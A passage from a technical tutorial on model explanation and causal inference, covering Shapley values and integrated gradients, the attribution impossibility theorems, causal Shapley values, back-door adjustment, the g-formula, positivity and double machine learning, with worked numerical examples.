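A message with both words is the input $(1, 1)$, and the baseline is a message with neither, $(0, 0)$. If we add the words one at a time, the first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients follows the line $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the slope for each word is 1 until $\alpha = 1/2$ and 0 afterwards, so each word scores 1/2. The gradient at $(1, 1)$ is 0, and deleting either word alone leaves the message flagged.

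Two other functions show that the scores give little information about such deletions. The product $x_1 x_2$ describes a filter that flags a message only if it contains both words, and $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ describes one that flags a message if it contains exactly one of them.

| At $(1,1)$, baseline $(0,0)$ | Either word | Both words | Exactly one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each word | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
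| Integrated gradients, each word | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gradient, each word | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Change in output from deleting one word | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Change in output from deleting both | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first two filters have identical attributions, yet deleting one word has no effect in the first and reverses the decision in the second. In the third, both words score zero even though deleting either one changes the decision. *Null importance* (2026) proves that a feature has a causal Shapley value of zero if intervening on it never changes the average output, but the third filter shows that the converse is false.

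The mismatch comes from the Shapley formula. Deleting feature $i$ from the actual input corresponds to only one difference in the formula, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, with all the other features present. With $d$ features, that difference has a weight of only $1/d$. The rest of the score comes from differences computed with other features missing too.

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use the first function to make the opposite complaint, that gradients and single deletions return zero even though both inputs are clearly relevant to the output. The complaint is reasonable if the aim is to share out responsibility, but zero is still the correct value for the effect of deleting one word.

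Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) also use a product in *Neural Network Attributions*. They take $y = ab$ with the baseline $(2, 2)$ and compare the inputs $(3, 5)$ and $(3, 100)$. Integrated gradients gives $a$ a score of about 3.5 for the first input and about 51 for the second, although $a$ is 3 in both. They call this misleading, but the effect of $a$ does depend on $b$: resetting $a$ to 2 lowers the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second. The score of 51 understates the second effect because it averages the effect of $a$ over values of $b$ from 2 to 100, when $b$ is actually 100.

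Their alternative is an average causal effect,

$$\text{ACE}(x_i = \alpha) = E[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \text{baseline}_i$$

where the baseline is by default the average of the first term over the range of $x_i$. The calculation assumes that inputs do not cause one another, though they may share a hidden cause. Completeness no longer holds, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues see no reason why causal effects should add up to the output. This is a well-defined effect, but an average can hide effects on individual inputs. If each word occurs independently in half of all messages, the filter for exactly one word flags half of them whether or not "prize" is present. The average effect of "prize" is zero, although adding or removing it reverses every decision.

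*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) considers only the change in a model's output from one particular input to another. Earlier methods split the part of this change that features produce jointly into equal shares, while *Aumann-SHAP* divides it according to the model's behaviour between the two inputs. The attributions are still shares of a joint change, so finding the effect of deleting a single word requires running the model without it.

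### The impossibility theorems

The three filters are small, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the problem is general. Their theorems cover complete and linear attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means, roughly, that if a model is a sum of parts, its scores are the sums of the parts' scores.

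Suppose a user has to decide from the scores alone how the model behaves near the input. The user may want to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, as a rejected loan applicant might, or whether the output depends on a suspicious feature at all. The theorems show that for a sufficiently rich class of models, such as neural networks, a test based on the scores can do no better than random guessing.

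The idea of the proof is visible with one feature. Take the input $x = 2$, the baseline 0 and three functions:

$$f_1(x) = \tfrac{x}{2}, \qquad f_2(x) = \min(x, 1), \qquad f_3(x) = \min(2x,\, 3 - x)$$

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness each gets a score of 1. But at $x = 2$ the first is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling. If a test outputs "rising" with probability $p$ when given a score of 1, it is right about $f_1$ with probability $p$ and about $f_3$ with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities add up to 1 for any $p$, as they would for a coin toss.

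A model with more features can be a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal averaging then score each feature by the change in its own function, and the same substitution works for any feature. If the reference is an average over data instead of a single baseline, the substitution also has to preserve that average. A flexible model can preserve it by changing its output far from the input being explained.

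The argument depends on the richness assumption. For linear models, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the slope exactly, and the slope is the same everywhere. The argument also requires some distance between the baseline and the region of interest. A user who only wants to know how the output changes when the single feature above returns to its baseline can get the answer from the score.

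Some later papers misdescribe the result. *The Attribution Impossibility* presents it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey present it as a conflict among desirable properties. But SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, and the theorems concern what a user can infer from such scores. The theorems show only that the scores mislead on some models, not that attributions fail on most trained networks.

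The theorems limit only tests that use the attribution scores alone, so they don't apply to tests that also run the model. At $x = 2.1$ the three functions return 1.05, 1 and 0.9, so one extra run is enough to distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely first, and find that repeated evaluations of the model can then outperform more complex attribution methods. Two runs of the spam filter, with and without "prize", show whether deleting the word would change the decision. Answering a question about every possible small change takes more runs, and the number depends on how sharply the output can vary between the tested points. With many features there are also too many combinations to test them all, so attributions are still useful for choosing what to test first.

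### Letting one feature act through another

All the interventions so far changed some inputs and held the rest fixed. But an applicant who starts to earn more may also save more, and a bank's model may use both income and savings. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that Janzing and colleagues capture only what changes the model's prediction (an engineer's notion of causality), not what changes the outcome (a scientist's notion).

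Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, take a position between the two. They still explain the model's prediction, but they let the features influence one another as they do in the world. Their value function is

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

where the intervention now acts on the real features. Features outside $S$ respond if they are effects of features in $S$, and otherwise keep their usual distribution. Each contribution then splits into a direct part, from changing the feature while the distribution of the unset features stays the same, and an indirect part, from the response of those features. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct parts.

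Suppose a model of bicycle rentals predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree and ignores the season. Winter days are on average 10 degrees colder than the yearly mean, but today, a winter day, is only 4 degrees colder, so the prediction is 400 rentals below average. Marginal Shapley values assign all −400 to temperature. Causal Shapley values assign −500 to the season and +100 to temperature, which reflects that the day is warm for winter.

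Even the causal Shapley value is not the total effect. Setting the season to winter lowers the average prediction by 1,000, because it lowers the expected temperature by 10 degrees. The causal Shapley value includes only half of this drop, because in half of the orderings the temperature is already fixed when the season is added. Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal, use only orderings in which causes come before their effects, so they assign the full −1,000 to the season. Temperature then gets +600 so that the scores add up to the required total.

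Heskes and colleagues found a similar contrast in real rental data from Washington, D.C. Their model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October 2012 and 6,241 for a day in December, both at about 13 degrees. The marginal values were almost the same for the two predictions, with most of the attribution going to temperature. The causal values divided the attribution between season and temperature, and they differed between the cool autumn day and the warm winter one.

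To show how much depends on the causal graph, they kept the data and the model fixed and varied only the graph. The model is $f = \beta x_2$, both features have a mean of zero, and the expected value of $X_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The unused feature $x_1$ gets these scores:

| Version | $X_1 \rightarrow X_2$ | $X_2 \rightarrow X_1$ | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
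| Conditional | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| Asymmetric conditional | $\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| Causal | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric causal | $\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 | 0 |

Both causal versions give $x_1$ credit only when it influences $X_2$. The second row shows Rozenfeld's objection to conditional averaging, since its score is the average of the asymmetric scores for the two opposite arrows. The asymmetric versions differ only when there is a hidden common cause. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) likewise treats them as equivalent when the graph is fully known.

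Asymmetric values, unlike symmetric ones, can change when an analyst adds a causal arrow of zero strength, even though the data and the model stay the same. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each feature scores 1/4 relative to the average output over all four input combinations. Adding a zero-strength arrow from the first feature to the second changes the asymmetric scores to 0 and 1/2, respectively.

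### What causal Shapley values assume

Janzing and colleagues' method requires no causal knowledge of the world, but causal Shapley values require a good deal. Heskes and colleagues reduce this requirement by accepting a partial ordering of the features. In the rental data, they put the long-term trend first, then the season, then all the weather variables. For features at the same level, an analyst must still decide whether their association comes from a hidden common cause or from influence on one another. The table shows why this decision matters. The data are the same in every column, so the analyst cannot use them to detect a wrong choice. Even with a complete graph, hidden confounding can leave some effects unidentifiable.

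The calculation also requires estimates of how some features vary given others, for which Heskes and colleagues assumed a multivariate normal distribution. Do-Shapley values can require a separate causal query for each of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, which is more than a million queries for 20 features (*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, 2025). *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) reduces the computation by using the graph's structure to group these subsets into equivalence classes, but leaves the consequences of a wrong graph to future research.

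An analyst who wants the effect on the real outcome has to assume still more. *CAS* (2026) starts from a different target, the expected difference in the outcome between two interventions for people with given characteristics:

$$E[Y(a_1) - Y(a_0) \mid X = x]$$

Here $Y(a)$ is the outcome a person would have under intervention $a$. The method first identifies this quantity, then divides it among features. Identification requires well-defined interventions, no unmeasured confounding given the recorded characteristics, and positivity, meaning that the data can contain every combination the calculation uses. It also requires that people who already received an intervention have the same outcome they would have had if assigned to it, and a stated assumption about whether one person's treatment affects another's outcome.

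## When can data and a causal graph give the effect of a group of features?

An analyst who cannot run an experiment can sometimes use existing data to calculate the effect of setting several features at once. The causal graph determines which other variables the calculation must average over, and how. Attributions help only with the first step, choosing which features to treat as a group.

### From attributions to modules

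Moradi (2025), in *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, describes a way to find such groups, called Modules of Influence. It starts from a table of attributions with one row per case and one column per feature, which can come from SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients. Two features belong together if they tend to get large scores in the same cases. By default, the method measures this with the cosine similarity of the absolute scores, where $\phi_i^{(s)}$ is the score of feature $i$ in case $s$:

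$$w_{ij} = \frac{\sum_s |\phi_i^{(s)}|\,|\phi_j^{(s)}|}{\sqrt{\sum_s (\phi_i^{(s)})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_s (\phi_j^{(s)})^2}}$$

Suppose the absolute scores in four patients are 3, 0, 3, 0 for blood pressure; 2, 0, 2, 0 for cholesterol; and 0, 1, 0, 1 for age. Blood pressure and cholesterol then have a similarity of 1, and age has a similarity of 0 with both.

The features become the nodes of a graph, and the similarities become the weights of its edges. An edge stays only if each feature is among the other's $k$ closest neighbours, with $k$ usually between 10 and 30. A community-detection algorithm then searches for groups with more weight inside them than chance would produce. A common measure of this is modularity:

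$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(w_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\Bigr)\,\mathbf{1}[i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same group}]$$

Here $d_i$ is the total weight of feature $i$'s edges and $m$ is the total weight of all edges. Repeating the procedure on 200 random resamples of the data shows whether the groups are stable.

In synthetic data with known groups, the method's modules scored 0.78 on an index of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Groups based on correlations between the raw features scored 0.52. This is good evidence that the method finds features that act together in a model, but not much evidence about causes. Two features' attribution scores can rise and fall together because the features share a hidden cause, one causes the other, or the model combines them. Moradi therefore calls the modules hypotheses and says that causal claims about them need experiments or further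 assumptions.

A module's attributions also don't reliably show how much the model's accuracy depends on that module. In one set of results, a module of six features had a mean attribution of 1.25, and a module of five features had a mean attribution of 0.11. Yet removing the five-feature module lowered the model's $R^2$, the share of variance it explains, by 0.026, while removing the six-feature module lowered it by 0.018.

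The causal quantity that Moradi proposes for a module $M$ is the module average causal effect:

$$\text{mACE}(M) = E\bigl[Y^{(x_M)} - Y^{(x_M')}\bigr] = E[Y \mid do(X_M = x_M)] - E[Y \mid do(X_M = x_M')]$$

$Y^{(x_M)}$ is the outcome a case would have if we set all the module's features to the values $x_M$. We define a module's effect by comparing this outcome under two settings, so the effect depends on which two we choose. For the lung-disease entries in a patient's record, we could compare "all present" with "all absent". We can find the effect on the model's output by running the model, but finding the effect on patients requires data and a causal graph.

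Moradi suggests approximating the intervention by replacing the module's values with random draws that fit the rest of the record, which avoids unrealistic inputs. But if the draws follow the data's conditional distribution, the replacement leaves the features' joint distribution unchanged, so the model's average output does not change either. The replacement can show how much the model's accuracy depends on the module, but it cannot give the mACE, which requires two definite settings.

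### The back-door criterion

Suppose patients can join an exercise programme after an operation. Let $X = 1$ if a patient joins, $Z = 1$ if the patient is under 60, and $Y = 1$ if the patient recovers within a month. Half of the patients are under 60. Of these, 80% join, compared with 20% of the older patients. The chance of recovery is

$$E[Y \mid X, Z] = 0.2 + 0.1X + 0.4Z$$

and age is the only common cause of joining and recovering. The programme therefore raises everybody's chance of recovery by 0.10.

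A direct comparison of the two groups gives a much larger number. Since the age groups are the same size, 80% of those who joined are under 60, and so are 20% of those who did not:

$$E[Y \mid X=1] = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.62$$

$$E[Y \mid X=0] = 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

The raw difference is 0.34, of which 0.24 comes from age. To remove that part, we compare patients of the same age and then average over the ages in the whole population. This is the back-door adjustment formula, which works for a module as well as for a single feature:

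$$E[Y \mid do(X_M = x_M)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid X_M = x_M, Z = z]\,P(Z = z)$$

The average is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.50$ with the programme and $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.40$ without it. The adjusted effect is therefore 0.10, which matches the difference at each value of $Z$. The adjustment changes only the weights. It uses $P(Z = z)$ for both settings, whereas the raw comparison uses $P(Z = z \mid X_M = x_M)$, which differs between them.

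The back-door criterion, which Judea Pearl published in 1993, tells us from the graph whether a set of variables $Z$ is suitable for this formula. It has two conditions:

- No variable in $Z$ is an effect, direct or indirect, of any feature in the module.
- $Z$ blocks every back-door path. A back-door path runs from a module feature to the outcome, begins with an arrow pointing into that feature, and passes through no other feature of the module.

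A path is a sequence of connected arrows, which can point in either direction. A variable in the middle of a chain ($A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C$) or a fork ($A \leftarrow B \rightarrow C$) blocks the path if we adjust for it. A collider ($A \rightarrow B \leftarrow C$) blocks the path unless we adjust for it or any of its effects.

One variable can be a confounder on one path and a collider on another. Zhao and Hastie draw a graph with these two back-door paths:

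$$X_1 \leftarrow X_4 \rightarrow Y \qquad\qquad X_1 \leftarrow X_3 \rightarrow X_4 \leftarrow X_5 \rightarrow Y$$

We must adjust for $X_4$ to block the path on the left, but doing so opens the path on the right. Adding either $X_3$ or $X_5$ to the adjustment set blocks the right path again.

An adjustment set can block a back-door path without containing the common cause. Xu and Gretton (2022), in *A Neural Mean Embedding Approach for Back-door and Front-door Adjustment*, describe patients with a hidden predisposition to illness that produces visible symptoms. If doctors choose the treatment by the symptoms alone, the back-door path is treatment ← symptoms ← predisposition → outcome, and adjusting for the recorded symptoms blocks it.

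### Partial dependence as adjustment

A partial dependence plot shows the average output of a model $f$ for each setting of the module, while the remaining features $X_C$ keep the values they have in the $n$ cases of the data:

$$\text{PD}(x_M) = E[f(x_M, X_C)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_M, x_C^{(i)}\bigr)$$

This is the marginal average that some versions of SHAP use. Zhao and Hastie point out that it is also the back-door formula with all the remaining features as the adjustment set. In the exercise example, a perfect model is $f(x, z) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.4z$. Its plot rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and this increase of 0.10 is the adjusted effect.

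We can read the plot as an effect in the world if the model is close to the true $E[Y \mid X]$, the remaining features satisfy the back-door criterion, and the data contain the combinations of values that the average uses. An ordinary prediction task doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, because people choose features for their predictive value and rarely ask which of them cause the others.

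Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models"*, separates this use from explaining the machine itself, where hidden confounding cannot arise. But even the effect on the output can depend on how the inputs are generated. Take two independent inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model that returns $X_2$. If nothing connects the inputs, changing $X_1$ does not change the output. But $X_2$ might be the product of $X_1$ and a hidden random sign, and then flipping $X_1$ in the world would reverse the output in every case. The data have the same distribution either way, so we can tell the two cases apart only if we know how the inputs are generated.

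Zhao and Hastie tried a causal reading on data that economists had collected in the 1970s from 506 areas of Boston to estimate what people would pay for clean air. The module was a single feature, the concentration of nitrogen oxides, and the outcome was the median value of owner-occupied homes. The other features included crime, rooms per home, distance from the city's employment centres, and the share of residents classed in the data as lower-status. For this reading, they assumed that pollution does not cause any of the other features and that those features block every back-door path.

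Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model, each built from many decision trees. The plots of home value were roughly flat at low pollutant concentrations and dropped at about 0.67 on the dataset's scale. One model behaved oddly between 0.6 and 0.7. For the random forest, they drew a separate curve for each area, and all the curves dropped sharply at about the same place. The plots do not support the original study's assumption that home values change smoothly with air quality.

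Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from confounding that the other features don't capture, and they say that their assumptions rest on their own judgement. The assumption that pollution causes none of the other features may be false. If richer households move away from dirty air, pollution changes who lives in an area, and the plot leaves out any resulting effect on home values. The agreement among the models does not show that the drop is causal, because all three used the same features and would share any bias from a missing one.

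The assumption is easier to defend for a feature that is set after most of the others. Zhao and Hastie studied the emotional tone of news titles, which editors usually choose near the end, in a dataset of 39,797 articles with 58 features. Articles with strongly emotional titles got up to 30% more shares in the raw comparison, but the difference was at most 10% after adjustment.

### Adjusting for an effect of the module

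Adjusting for a variable that the module influences removes part of the effect we want to measure. Zhao and Hastie's Boston data also include each area's distance from the employment centres. Homes farther out were worth more. At short distances, the partial dependence plot showed the opposite trend, with homes closer to the centres worth more than otherwise similar homes farther away. Distance may affect home values partly through things like crime, which the plot holds fixed. Both trends can be correct, but someone asking how being farther from the city changes a home's value needs the first trend.

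Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, give an example with exact equations. Parents' income $P$ affects school funding $F$, and both affect graduates' starting salary $S$:

$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad S = F - P^2 + \text{noise}$$

Raising income $P$ from 0 to 1 raises salaries by 2 through funding and lowers them by 1 directly, so salaries rise by 1 overall. A partial dependence plot of the true function holds funding fixed and shows a fall of 1. Loftus and colleagues prove that when features cause one another, a partial dependence plot shows only the direct effect. Their alternative adds a causal model of the features, so funding changes with income and the plot shows the total effect on the model's prediction.

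The error can also create an association where no effect exists. If an earlier exposure affects the variable we adjust for, and a hidden variable influences both that variable and the outcome, then the variable we adjust for is a collider, and adjusting for it opens a path between the exposure and the outcome. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that ordinary adjustment fails when an earlier exposure affects a later confounder because it blocks part of the earlier exposure's effect and can open new paths to the outcome.

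For a single feature, we can often avoid the problem by leaving the variables it affects out of the adjustment set. This may not be possible for a module of several features, because a variable that one feature affects can be a confounder for another.

### The g-formula

Suppose the exercise programme now has two courses. A lottery decides who takes the first one ($X_1$). Afterwards, some patients can walk well ($L = 1$). The first course raises the chance of this from 0.3 to 0.7. Doctors then offer the second course ($X_2$) more often to patients who walk well. The chance of recovery is

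$$E[Y \mid X_1, L, X_2] = 0.1 + 0.1X_1 + 0.4L + 0.2X_2$$

and the graph has these arrows:

$$X_1 \rightarrow L \rightarrow X_2, \qquad X_1 \rightarrow Y, \qquad L \rightarrow Y, \qquad X_2 \rightarrow Y$$

We want the effect of the whole module, that is, of taking both courses rather than neither. Walking ability $L$ confounds the effect of the second course on recovery, so we can't ignore it. But $L$ is also an effect of the first course, so the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for it. No adjustment set satisfies the criterion, even though we have measured all the relevant variables.

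The g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986, handles this by following the causal order. It sets $X_1$, lets $L$ take the distribution that follows from this setting, and then sets $X_2$:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1, X_2 = x_2)] = \sum_{l} E[Y \mid X_1 = x_1, L = l, X_2 = x_2]\;P(L = l \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

If everybody takes both courses, 70% walk well. If nobody takes either, 30% do:

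$$E[Y \mid do(1,1)] = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.68$$

$$E[Y \mid do(0,0)] = 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.22$$

The effect of the module is 0.46.

Back-door adjustment for $L$ would use the same proportion $q = P(L = 1)$ for both settings:

$$(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4q + 0.2) - (0.1 + 0.4q) = 0.30$$

The result is 0.30 whatever $q$ is. It leaves out 0.16, the part of the first course's effect that comes from better walking, $0.4 \times (0.7 - 0.3)$. A partial dependence plot of a perfect model would also show 0.30. Ignoring $L$ gives too large an effect if doctors give the second course to 80% of the patients who walk well and to 20% of the others. The raw difference between patients who took both courses and patients who took neither is then 0.62.

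The g-formula has its own condition on the graph, which we check for each of the module's features in causal order. The measured variables that come before a feature must block every back-door path from it to the outcome, except paths through later features of the module. In the example, the lottery leaves no back-door path into $X_1$, and $X_1$ and $L$ together block those into $X_2$. Each feature can therefore have its own adjustment set, whereas the back-door criterion requires one set for the whole module.

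The same structure is common in medicine, and *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes two cases. Doctors prescribed the HIV drug zidovudine partly based on a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and earlier doses had influenced that count. In rheumatoid arthritis, patients' level of disability predicts whether they will get the drug methotrexate, and methotrexate reduces disability.

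Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, constructed a hypothetical cohort of 15,000 people in which the outcome under every setting is known. There are two exposures and one confounder between them, which the first exposure influences. The table gives the average risk under two settings, as different methods estimate it:

| Method | Neither exposure | Both exposures | Difference |
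|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.66 | 0.48 | −0.18 |
| Raw comparison | 0.39 | 0.51 | +0.12 |
| Back-door formula with the confounder | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| g-formula | 0.66 | 0.48 | −0.18 |

The two exposures together lower the risk considerably. The raw comparison makes them look harmful, and the back-door formula makes them look useless.

Adjusting in the wrong way can also make a treatment with no effect look harmful, as Hernán and Robins (2024) show in *Causal Inference: What If*. In their hypothetical trial of 32,000 HIV patients, the treatment has no effect on anyone's final health score. Treatment is assigned at random at the start, but a month later patients with a low CD4 count are more likely to get it. The early treatment raises the count, and a hidden variable, immune system damage, affects both the count and the final score.

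| CD4 count after a month | Share of those untreated at the start | Their mean score | Share of those treated at the start | Their mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | 84 | 50% | 76 |
| Low | 75% | 52 | 50% | 44 |

Whether patients get treatment in the second month makes no difference to these scores. Within each row, treated patients score 8 points lower than untreated ones. The CD4 count is a collider here: a patient who has a low count despite treatment probably has more severe immune damage than one who has a low count without it. Averaging the rows with any common set of weights would still give −8, and ignoring the count when comparing patients treated both times with those never treated gives −13.3. The g-formula weights each column by its own shares:

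$$0.25 \times 84 + 0.75 \times 52 = 60, \qquad 0.5 \times 76 + 0.5 \times 44 = 60$$

The difference is zero, which is correct. The calculation doesn't need the hidden immune damage, because the measured count blocks the path from that damage to the second treatment decision.

### Positivity

All of these formulas compare cases that have different module settings but the same values of the adjustment variables. Positivity is the requirement that such cases can occur. For back-door adjustment, it says that

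$$P(X_M = x_M \mid Z = z) > 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad P(Z = z) > 0$$

for both settings in the comparison. For the g-formula, the same must hold for each feature in turn, given the earlier variables. If every patient under 60 joined the exercise programme, the data would contain no younger patients without it, and no method could calculate their recovery without assuming something about it. The pneumonia records came close to this problem, because so few asthmatics in them had gone without the better care.

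Modules make positivity harder to satisfy. A module of ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible settings. Comparing "all present" with "all absent" uses only two of them, but the data must contain both in every group that the adjustment variables define. Five yes-or-no adjustment variables define 32 groups, so the data must contain 64 kinds of cases. If the module's features are strongly correlated, settings with only some features present will be especially rare.

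A model returns a prediction even for combinations of features that never occur, so parts of a plot can be extrapolation without looking any different from the rest. Zhao links positivity to this problem. In the school example, funding at an income of 1 averages about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Comparing incomes of 0 and 1 at the same low funding therefore requires predictions for schools with an income of 1 and funding near 0, which is ten standard deviations below the average for that income. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on such data. At fixed funding, its predicted salaries rose with income, although the true direct effect of income was to lower them. The missing combinations are a likely reason.

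When positivity fails, an analyst can estimate a different effect. Moradi describes "soft" interventions, which shift a module's values slightly from where they already are. For example, estimating the effect of raising every family's income by 5% requires data only on families with slightly higher incomes. This tells us less than the effect of moving everyone from poverty to wealth, but it may be possible to estimate from the data. The analyst can also restrict the study to groups in which both settings occur, but the result then applies only to those groups.

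### Estimating the effect

Once a formula identifies the effect, an analyst must estimate the formula's terms from a limited number of cases. Regression and weighting model different parts of the data, and double machine learning combines the two.

**Regression** models the outcome. For back-door adjustment, the analyst trains a model to predict $Y$ from the module and the adjustment variables, then uses it to predict $Y$ twice for every case, once with the module at $x_M$ and once at $x_M'$. The average difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect. Xu and Gretton do this with neural networks, including for problems where the treatment is an image rather than a single number.

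For the g-formula, the analyst works backwards through the causal order. To estimate the result of taking both exercise courses:

1. Train a model to predict recovery from $X_1$, $L$ and $X_2$.
2. For each patient who took the first course, predict recovery with $X_2$ set to 1. The prediction is 0.8 for those who walk well and 0.4 for the others.
3. Average these predictions over the patients who took the first course, of whom 70% walk well: $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.68$.

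The average in the last step covers only patients who took the first course, so it includes the course's effect on walking. If variables before $X_1$ also confound its effect, the analyst replaces the average with a second regression. The estimate depends on the outcome models being accurate.

**Weighting** uses a model of how cases come to have their module settings. The analyst estimates the probability of each case's actual setting, given the variables in the adjustment set, and weights the case by one divided by that probability. In the single-course example with 1,000 patients, 400 of those who joined are under 60 and 100 are older. Each younger patient has a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$ and each older patient a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$, so each group counts as 500 patients. Their weighted average recovery is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.50$, the same as before.

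For a module of several features, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the successive settings. In the two-course example, if the lottery picks half of the patients, the product for a patient who took both courses and walks well is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so the weight is $1/0.4 = 2.5$. For a patient who took both and does not walk well, the weight is $1/(0.5 \times 0.2) = 10$. These weights again give 0.68.

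Weighting makes weak positivity visible, because rare settings get very large weights. If only one older patient in 1,000 joined the programme, that patient would stand in for all 1,000. The estimate also depends on the model of the probabilities. When Shinozaki and Suzuki used a slightly too simple model, the estimated effect of both exposures changed from −0.18 to −0.16.

Six yes-or-no features have 64 possible settings, and larger modules soon have too many to estimate separately. Analysts can then assume a simple form for the effects, called a marginal structural model, and fit it to the weighted data. In Shinozaki and Suzuki's cohort, the average risk is exactly $0.66 - 0.14a_1 - 0.04a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two exposures. An analyst who wrongly assumed that both exposures had the same effect would estimate −0.09 for each. The estimated joint effect would still be correct,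 but the estimated risk with the second exposure alone would be 0.57 instead of 0.62.

**Double machine learning** uses a model of the outcome and a model of the module together. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published it in 2018. In its simplest version, which assumes that the effect is the same for everybody, it has four steps:

1. Divide the cases into several parts. For each part, train the models on the other parts only.
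2. Predict each case's module setting from the adjustment variables, and subtract the prediction from the actual setting.
3. Predict each case's outcome from the same variables, without the module, and subtract this prediction too.
4. Regress the leftover outcome on the leftover module setting. The slope is the estimated effect.

In the single-course example, the predicted chance of joining is 0.8 for younger patients and 0.2 for older ones. Their predicted recovery, averaged over those who join and those who do not, is 0.68 and 0.22:

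| Patients | Joining minus prediction | Average recovery minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60, joined | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Under 60, did not join | −0.8 | −0.08 |
| 60 or over, joined | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 60 or over, did not join | −0.2 | −0.02 |

In every row, the second number is a tenth of the first, so the slope is 0.10. Dividing the data matters because a flexible model partly memorises the cases it trains on. Subtracting its predictions for those same cases would remove some of the variation that the last step needs.

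If the effect differs between people, a more general version starts from the regression estimate and corrects it with weighted prediction errors. For the average outcome when everybody joins, the estimate is the average over all cases of

$$\hat g(1, Z) + \frac{X}{\hat e(Z)}\bigl(Y - \hat g(1, Z)\bigr)$$

where $\hat g$ is the predicted recovery and $\hat e$ is the predicted probability of joining. Suppose the outcome model ignores age and predicts 0.62 for everyone who joins. If the probabilities are right, the weighted errors average −0.12, which corrects the estimate to 0.50. The same correction for patients who do not join turns 0.28 into 0.40, and the effect is again 0.10. If the outcome model is right and the probabilities are wrong, the errors average zero and the estimate stays correct.

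When both models are somewhat wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. If the predicted outcome is off by 0.1 and the probabilities are off by 10%, the bias is at most about 0.01. This is the main reason to use the method with machine-learning models, whose predictions are often good but rarely exact. Dance, Orbanz and Gretton (2026), in *Interventional Processes For Causal Uncertainty Quantification*, note that estimators of this kind give valid confidence intervals in large samples for average effects of treatments that take only a few values. Estimating a whole curve, such as the effect of every possible dose, is harder and requires more assumptions. Existing methods for doing so are also sensitive to weak positivity.

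None of these safeguards corrects a wrong choice of formula. If an analyst applied the four steps to the two exercise courses and adjusted for walking ability, the estimated effects would be 0.1 for the first course and 0.2 for the second. With enough patients, the confidence interval for the module would narrow around 0.30, although the true effect is 0.46. Versions of the method for successive treatments avoid this by applying the correction at each step of the g-formula. A missing confounder is a different problem, because then even the right formula lacks a variable it needs, as with the discounts in the subscriber simulation.

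## What can be done when a confounder was not measured?

In the subscriber simulation, the data did not include customers' need for the product, which influenced both their discounts and their renewals. With data on only a cause $X$ and an outcome $Y$, an analyst can't correct for a hidden confounder $U$, because $U$ could account for any part of the association. A more flexible model does not help. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proved that even a neural network expressive enough to represent the true causal system can reproduce the observational data perfectly and still predict the wrong effects of interventions. The paper's method adds a causal graph and works out whether the graph and the data together determine the effect.

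### The front-door criterion

Pearl (1995) showed that measuring a mediator $M$ can sometimes make up for the missing confounder. The simplest graph in which this works is

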